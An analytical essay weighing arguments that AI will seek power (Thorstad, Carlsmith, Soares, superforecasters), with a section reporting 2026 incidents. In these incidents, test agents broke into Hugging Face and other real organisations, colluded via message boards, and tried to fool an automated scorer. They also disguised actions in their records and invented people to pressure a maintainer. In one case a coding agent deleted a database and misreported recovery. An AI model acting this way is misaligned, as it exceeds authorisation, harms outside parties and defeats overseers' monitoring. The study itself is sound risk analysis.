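Thorstad's deepest objection is to inferring which rewards are likely from which are possible. A person might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that does not mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rankings that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most possible arrangements of a machine's values might favour avoiding shutdown even if training hardly ever produced those arrangements.

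An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes several of the same points, so the two papers are best treated as one critic's case. It adds what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, in which theorists credit an AI system with enough intelligence to overpower humanity, then model it as a simple reward-maximiser that could not understand why it should not do so.

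These objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence of danger. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because although he mentions Turner's work as a formal version of a similar argument, he tries not to rely on models that maximise a utility function. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that training could make false. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they see, which might produce systems that never consider it. He doubts this because such a system would have to plan with an accurate model of the world, in which power would help it, yet consistently overlook that fact.

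#### How bad the goals would have to be

Thorstad notes that a system would be misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, but it would hardly be a threat to humanity. A system would be willing to disempower everyone only if it gave human control far too little weight, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed the loss. He thinks defenders of the argument have not shown that training would produce errors this large.

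Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

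The exchange is good evidence that the model can recognise the problem, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want. He writes that the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake, because a system with other objectives could use the same understanding to tell people what they hope to hear. Thorstad accepts that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it, but says that defenders must give a reason to expect moral motivation poor enough to cause catastrophe.

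Carlsmith argues that developers mostly choose systems by their behaviour and have little direct control over their goals, so they may not notice that a system has learned the wrong goal, as the shield-gathering system did. Thorstad answers that the known cases involve very simple systems, and that broader training makes such errors rarer and narrower. This is plausible for errors that show up in behaviour. But broader training would do less to expose a wrong goal if the system behaved well throughout training because it understood that this would get it released.

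### Resistance to correction

Gallow's work gives some support to the claim that an AI system would resist correction. In one of his examples, an AI agent called Sia can keep her desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or let someone change her desires, after which she will choose a. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible futures, so if the values of the three are random draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one is a future in which she keeps them. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. He does not infer that it would try to eliminate humanity, since people might help to satisfy its desires as well as threaten them.

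Weaker systems are less able to resist correction, and they have more reason to cooperate because they are less likely to win a conflict. People might therefore see clumsy attempts at power-seeking, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, well before any system could do lasting harm. He expects these warnings to be valuable if they come early enough, but gives several reasons they might not suffice.

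Harm from power-seeking might not stay bounded because developers may correct a system's behaviour without changing its objective. Punishing a system for lying, for example, could teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. People will also notice fewer attempts to gain power as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems' objectives have improved. A fall in the number of incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their systems had become better at hiding it.

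Even a clear warning may not stop everyone. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem continues to grow. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which should make a quick response more likely. In the illustrative model, responding on day 30 instead of day 60 prevents about 95% of the loss.

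### Practical limits on gaining power

Carlsmith emphasises that seeking power is much easier than getting and keeping it. A system could be better than any human at some important task and still lose to large groups of people with good technology, including AI systems of their own. It might try to improve itself, but this could require data, real-world experiments and a lot of computing power. If its developers needed enormous resources to train it, training a better version could take even more.

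Secrecy would be important and hard to maintain. Governments, banks, computing centres and factories are likely to watch for unauthorised activity. A system might avoid notice by impersonating people or operating through a shell company, but developing new technology or manufacturing goods can require infrastructure that is hard to hide.

With more computing power, a system could run more copies of itself or run them faster. It could try to steal this power, or rent or buy it with stolen money, but it would have to get past the security in place by then. It might also have to compete with many paying customers for the same machines. Making more chips would be slow, and a single semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars.

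Such limits would greatly reduce the total harm in the illustrative model. If the system could never reach enough computers to do more than $1 billion of harm a day, growth at a net 10% a day would bring it to that ceiling after about 46 days. The total after 90 days would be about $54 billion, compared with $810 billion without the ceiling. Anyone who uses exponential growth to justify a very large estimate should therefore explain what resources the system would use to grow and why they would not run out.

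Carlsmith expects that by the time such capable systems exist, people would have much better ways of detecting and stopping them than they had in 2021, partly because they would have AI help. Misaligned systems might also obstruct one another, since they would compete for the same resources, or they might cooperate.

This help is least reliable if many systems share the same flaw. Carlsmith considers a world where almost all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and drive most scientific and economic growth. Humans could lose control in that world without any single system dominating. He compares people in that world to chimpanzees today, which have little power even though no single human rules the planet. The share of capable systems that are misaligned may therefore matter more than how fast any one of them can grow.

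Practical limits could also affect when a system acts. A strategic system is less likely to try to gain power if it expects to fail, so strong defences might deter it. But a system that kept the same objectives could try later if the defences weakened or its abilities improved. A long period without incidents would be reassuring only if people could check what the system was trying to achieve.

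## What incidents and tests with AI agents show so far

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked computers or people outside the test. Investigators could read much of the models' chain of thought, the text they generated while working out what to do, so these cases offer some evidence about why the agents acted as well as the damage they did.

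### What the agents reached

An earlier and much smaller case came from ordinary use. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a business run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he was able to. This looks like a passive failure, because the agent gained nothing from the deletion and did nothing to hinder the recovery except give wrong advice.

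The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began in a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

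OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored material in someone's account at another company. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

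OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran during the hour or so it was online, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure through one of them. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

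The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

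| 2026 case | Organisations affected | Duration | Published loss | Investigators' view of the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, an account at another company, and OpenAI itself | 8–13 July outside OpenAI; until 19 July inside it | "Significant cost" to OpenAI, no amount | Passing or fooling the test |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the malicious software | Separate runs from April onwards | No amount given | Completing the exercise, mostly in the belief that it was simulated |
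| AISI's tests | GitHub users and others whom agents contacted | 25–28 July | No resulting real-world harm found | Completing the task |

### How people regained control

People regained control in each case, though not always quickly or deliberately. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait.

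OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when agents had already gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Staff then found another version from the same model family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July, and the repairs happened to erase their message board. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents had built another board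 by the next day.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. OpenAI has improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the estimate shows that there were warning signs to detect, but it is weaker evidence of how well monitoring will catch something unfamiliar.

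Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for longer. The earliest dated from April, and the company found them on 23 and 24 July. The two affected organisations it had contacted by 30 July had detected nothing. AISI responded fastest, shutting down every run within an hour of a security alert. By then, however, the agents had been acting without permission for three days. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

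### What the incidents cost

These accounts contain almost no dollar figures. OpenAI reports that the security work that followed, including a pause in some training, came at "significant cost" and delayed its research. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, but its disclosure gives no cost for any of this. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, supplied by OpenAI, to analyse the evidence over six days.

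Suppose the Hugging Face attack cost everyone involved a total of $100 million, including the delays at OpenAI. That figure is invented and could be far too high, but it is still only a tenth of $1 billion and one ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's $1 trillion. The agents' conduct resembles what California's SB 53 describes, since they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's controls. But none of the accounts reports a death, an injury or property damage close to the law's thresholds.

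The cost of repairs is also a poor measure of the damage the agents could have done. Someone with administrator access to several groups of machines can often delete or corrupt what is on them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The agents' goals partly limited the damage in this case, whereas in the ordinary failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike the limit was what the faulty software could reach. An agent whose goals were served by destruction might have done much more damage with the same access. Estimating how much would require knowing what was on the machines and how good the backups were.

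### Test scores and power

All the investigators of the Hugging Face attack concluded that the agents were trying to do well on the test, but they differ on how the attack was supposed to help. Hugging Face's staff, whose later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions, according to an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which had about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, concluded that many agents had already worked out the right flags by cheating but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. These agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

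This was power-seeking as well as cheating, because the agents collected credentials, computers and administrator rights that they expected to help them reach a goal, in this case a test score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and went after access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the rest of the group information.

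Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale. It needed an account to publish its software and an email address to open the account, and it treated a phone number as a requirement for the email address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, all unsuccessful, although nobody had given it the goal of having money.

Thorstad distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing so much that humanity would permanently lose control. These cases are good evidence that current agents sometimes pursue useful forms of power without permission, a claim that until recently rested mostly on theory and toy environments. They are not evidence of the extreme version, because the agents the investigators describe sought access for the sake of a test that would soon be over.

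How misaligned the agents were depends on what they believed was real. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the details are less reassuring. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and did not stop. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake. The research model did stop once it realised that it had broken into a real company.

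The Hugging Face agents had less of an excuse, because their instructions allowed only one way of attacking the target, and several wrote that going after an outside company was probably unauthorised. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. This is more worrying for estimates of future harm than a false belief would be. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might well have kept Claude off the internet, but OpenAI's agents already had a rule and worked around it.

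The disclosures do not look like a stunt to show off powerful products, though the legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to the police and did not yet know whose agents were responsible. AISI has no model to sell. A more reasonable worry is that companies control much of the evidence. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The two agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published. METR says that, apart from cuts it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

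### Rates from tests and facts from incidents

An incident shows what harm occurred and what contained it on one occasion. A controlled test can also show how often agents behave in a certain way, because testers count the runs without that behaviour too. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%).

Those percentages describe behaviour under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had what they needed to do the task. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had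 left behind.

Anthropic's search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a much lower rate than AISI's overall 10 in 122. Over a million runs, AISI's rate would mean about 82,000 with unauthorised actions, while Anthropic's would mean about 43 with a break-in. The two organisations counted somewhat different things in different settings, so neither number is wrong. But multiplying either rate by the number of agents in commercial use assumes that customers' work resembles the test that produced it.

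Tests are more useful for finding out which conditions matter. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The company calls these experiments preliminary. If they hold up, rates from stripped-down tests greatly overstate the danger in normal use.

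Nobody has yet measured whether the same agents would have done something worse if it had helped them, which is the most important question for the size of future losses. The Decoder reported that METR had argued that investigations of such incidents should cover this question, but it fell outside the scope METR agreed with OpenAI. METR also had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

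### How much a warning shot should change

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which is also Carlsmith's term for early, clumsy attempts at power-seeking. The more strongly someone already expected such an event, the less it should change their mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10% probability to the claim that more capable agents will one day do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. If the claim is true, they would have put the chance of break-ins like these by 2026 at 80%, and if it is false, at 40%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives:

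P(claim | break-ins) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 18%

The losses were also small. Hardly anyone expected the agents of 2026 to do $1 billion of damage, so this person might have given small losses a 95% chance if the claim is true and a 99% chance if it is false. Taking the small losses into account lowers this person's probability for the claim from 18.2% to 17.6%. Small losses are weak evidence about more capable systems because people who fear those systems and people who don't both expected small losses at this stage.

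The same calculation shows that the break-ins give little support to very large estimates. The rise from 10% to 18% comes entirely from assuming that break-ins were twice as likely if the claim is true. A sceptic might say that persistent agents will cheat on impossible hacking tests whether or not the claim is true, and would therefore use the same percentage in both cases and stay at 10%. The incidents also can't show how large the loss would be. Getting from $100 million to $1 trillion takes a 10,000-fold increase, and the only reason to expect one is the separate argument that an agent's power could grow faster than people can contain it.

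It would also be a mistake to treat the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as three independent pieces of evidence. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's and AISI's. All the 2026 cases arose in hacking tests with safeguards turned down, and Anthropic looked for cases only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Evidence that agents can keep access while people are trying to remove it would be more informative than more break-ins of the same sort. A little such evidence already exists. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

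Carlsmith expects such warnings to become rarer as systems get better at judging which attempts would fail, whether or not their objectives improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, this was a major warning shot and might be the last.

The agents' behaviour gives that worry some support. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, agents disguised some of their actions in the record. These were small trials, and where agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. They also wrote out their plans in their chains of thought, which is largely why investigators could reconstruct the motive. If later models planned the same things without writing them down, investigators would have much less evidence to find.

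Anthropic's cases are partly evidence against Carlsmith's concern that a strategic system would behave better in a test than in the real world. The Claude models attacked real companies largely because they mistook the real world for a test. The newest of the three also stopped without being told to, though Anthropic cautions against reading much into a single run. If incidents become less frequent, chains of thought may show whether models no longer aim to get forbidden access or have only become more careful about seeking it. This will work only while developers avoid rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, since that could teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts.

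## Probabilities multiplied step by step

Evidence from incidents can only change a probability someone has already chosen. In 2021, Carlsmith chose a probability for each of the six premises in his argument, and more than thirty people have since reviewed the premises and given their own. Trillion-dollar damage and permanent disempowerment are separate premises, so their estimates show how likely they think each outcome is and how often they expect the first to lead to the second.

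### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith asks what will happen by 2070, a date near enough for many of his readers to live to see the answer. His numbers are credences, meaning probabilities that express how strongly he believes something. He gives each premise a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability that the whole list comes true:

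P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given". In the table, the last column multiplies the credences down to that row.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
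| 4. Damage: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for. It draws on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. His main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work people want done without together forming an APS system.

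He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems. But companies might misjudge the safety of a profitable system, or knowingly release a risky one to keep up with competitors. He admitted he had not thought very much about the final 95%, which depends on what the lost future would have been worth.

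Carlsmith's estimates imply a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage and a 5.4% chance that permanent disempowerment follows as well. That leaves an 8.1% chance of trillion-dollar damage without permanent disempowerment, so on these estimates humanity would keep at least some power in most cases of damage on that scale.

He puts little weight on the exact result. Using low and high inputs for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

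In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new credences for the separate premises, so readers can't tell whether he now thinks trillion-dollar damage is more likely. Doubling his credence in disempowerment to 80% would raise the overall estimate to about 10% and leave the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 13.5%. Doubling his credence in alignment difficulty instead would produce the same overall estimate but raise the chance of that damage to 27%.

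### The trillion-dollar threshold

Carlsmith compares his $1 trillion threshold with the cost of past disasters. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which he puts at $160 billion in 2021 dollars. In a footnote, he adds the cost of Chernobyl and an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Damage in one country can therefore be sixteen times his threshold without bringing humanity close to permanent disempowerment.

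He gives a 13.5% credence that total damage will pass $1 trillion, but he does not estimate how far past it the total might go. The expected loss from such damage is therefore at least 0.135 × $1 trillion, or $135 billion, over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. If damage that passed the threshold always came to $16 trillion, the expected loss would be about $2.2 trillion. His credence is compatible with both figures and with far higher ones.

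He does not say how the risk is spread over time either. If it is spread evenly, 13.5% over 49 years is about 0.3% a year, which is far too small to test against the record of past cyber catastrophes.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why the damage might stay below $1 trillion even if the first three premises are true. He expects a good number of warning shots first, so damage on this scale would require people to see them and still respond inadequately. The misaligned systems might also have limited abilities, or goals too short-term to make large-scale harm worthwhile. Finally, companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such major mistakes.

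Together these reasons lower his credence only to 65%, because by this stage of the argument he is already assuming that people badly want APS systems and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use the dangerous systems anyway and others to feel pressure to follow. He is also pessimistic about international coordination and about holding developers accountable for the harm they cause others. Quoting the 65% without the assumptions it depends on overstates his estimate almost fivefold.

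### From damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith warns that there is "a very big difference" between $1 trillion of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity. He can imagine AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, and people containing each failure. A serious incident might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and a frightening enough incident might lead to global bans that would otherwise seem out of the question.

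People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though Carlsmith thinks the reduction may have done more harm than good. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons than had occurred by 2021.

Correction could still fail. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, people will have less time to learn from each failure. Safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage, including developers who use AI to defend against misaligned systems. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after release and seek power only once other systems had disrupted society enough to improve their chances. In that case, the trillion dollars of damage would make further power-seeking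 more likely.

People might also end up sharing power with a system they could not correct. For example, a system could have so many backup copies that removing it would mean shutting down the internet, and people might choose to live with it instead. Carlsmith thinks this situation would already be dire, and he doubts it would be stable if the system had long-term goals. The 60% he leaves for avoiding permanent disempowerment therefore includes outcomes much worse than an expensive repair.

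In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the damage premise and the disempowerment premise a probability of 95% each. He thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He expects the usefulness of thinking to jump as its quality improves. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds could not replace 100,000 hours by trained software engineers. Similarly, a system that understood 90% of what it needed to build deadly nanomachines would not have 90% of their effect, so AI might go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between.

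In a reply published with the review, Carlsmith found the example of the children fairly convincing but doubted the one about nanomachines. He noted that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took time to reach the range needed to cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to tell a story in which one AI system takes over the world without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability. Soares thought these abilities, and others that people have not yet thought of, were easily enough to support his case.

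They also disagree about whether people would learn from a trillion-dollar disaster. Soares calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicts that the world will not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He expects commercial pressure to make AI even harder to restrain. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares concedes that such a disaster might be enough, but thinks it very unlikely that an AI system would do that much harm without going on to do more.

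Carlsmith was sympathetic enough to the idea of a narrow gap to consider revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link with trillion-dollar damage. His view allows for a series of increasingly damaging failures that people contain, while on Soares's view the damage would probably jump from modest to total.

### How other reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review Carlsmith's draft. Its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, acknowledged that some of the claims were imprecise and asked only for a loose sense of what the reviewers believed. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, about the premises and took the median of their final answers in May 2023.

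The next table compares some of the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster, and Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad are philosophers. The last two columns show products of each reviewer's own credences. For the superforecasters, they show products of the group's median credences for each premise.

| Reviewer | Damage, given premises 1–3 | Disempowerment, given premises 1–4 | Implied chance of damage over $1 trillion by 2070 | Implied chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 |
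|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 47% | 44% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.0045% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the probability of trillion-dollar damage, at 13.5% and 10%, but differ tenfold on disempowerment. Their agreement about damage is partly a coincidence, because the superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability (42%, against his 21%) but then thought damage much less likely if those premises were true. They put the chance that such damage leads to disempowerment at 5%, an eighth of his 40%. The choice between these two sources therefore has little effect on an estimate of the economic risk but a large effect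 on an estimate of permanent disempowerment.

The pessimists also assign a lower probability than the superforecasters to a disaster that people recover from. Soares's estimates imply less than a 4% chance of trillion-dollar damage without permanent disempowerment, compared with about 10% for the superforecasters.

Forecasters can agree about the danger even when one gives a much lower overall probability. Wallace considers damage and disempowerment more likely than Carlsmith does, once misaligned systems are feasible and tempting to use. His overall estimate is low mainly because he gives only a 10% chance that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If people build them much sooner, his other answers imply an alarming level of risk.

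Thorstad doubts later steps in the argument, giving a 0.1% probability to alignment being difficult and questioning whether disempowerment would be permanent. Even with Carlsmith's 40% in place of his 0.1%, the chance of permanent disempowerment would be only about 0.009%. He remained sceptical in 2026, concluding that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking.

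Two other reviewers' estimates show why damage and disempowerment need separate probabilities. Given the first three premises, Leopold Aschenbrenner put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 65%. He put the chance that such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment at only 20%, because he expects people to correct most failures with the help of better security, control over computing power and other AI systems. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team put the same chances at 10% and 90%, expecting warning shots to prevent most large failures but having little hope of recovery from one that did happen. Multiplying each pair gives similar chances of permanent disempowerment, 13% and 9%, although Aschenbrenner considers trillion-dollar damage more than six times as likely.

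These estimates don't come from a representative sample. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about these issues are much more concerned than average. Including superforecasters partly offsets this, but their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that both could be right because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

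The implied chances of permanent disempowerment range from 0.00002% to 69%, a factor of about three million. The highest answers would almost entirely determine an average, so it would show little about the others.

### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% has more to do with the number of premises than with the evidence. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%, so an argument with n steps gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, near their geometric mean of 4.4%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and badly underestimated his chances.

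Multiplication is valid if the probabilities are right, but people often fail to raise a later probability enough once they assume the earlier steps are true. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Imagine that alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment all depend on how competently the world handles AI. There is an even chance that it copes badly, in which case each step has an 80% chance, or copes well, in which case each has 20%. Taken alone, each step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is more than twice as high:

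(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 26%

If the first two steps have happened, the world is probably coping badly, and the chance of the third is about 76%.

Carlsmith raises this problem himself. He also warns that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high credence, so that every extra premise pulls the result down, and that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. His figure is therefore a lower bound. But he thinks an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

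Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers everything from the systems' goals to the failure of every human response, and someone who gives it 50% may not have noticed how much it requires. The argument also leaves out disasters that cost trillions of dollars and then end, so it can't help anyone estimate economic damage.

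Carlsmith thinks the right number of steps depends on the claim. His example is a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, soon after you win the lottery. This combines several unlikely events, and treating it as a single claim would be a mistake. If one cause drives several steps, he would make that cause a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests rapid progress or general incompetence, but he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds.

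As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises: that advanced AI will be feasible to build (65%), that it will be difficult to align (35%), and that it will disempower humanity to a degree that amounts to catastrophe (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. The match is only weak support for that estimate, because he already knew it and tried to keep his probabilities consistent with it. He says the exercise probably does little to remove bias.

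Carlsmith also restated the premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave about a 95% chance of safety. Soares objects that this framing favours safety, since the failure of any one premise is enough to avoid the catastrophe. He argues that a fairer test would list things that must all go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. People might survive with less time, or solve an easy problem without an especially competent research community.

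Several people who used both methods did get lower answers by multiplying:

| Forecaster | Product of the premises | Overall or direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | Above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% |

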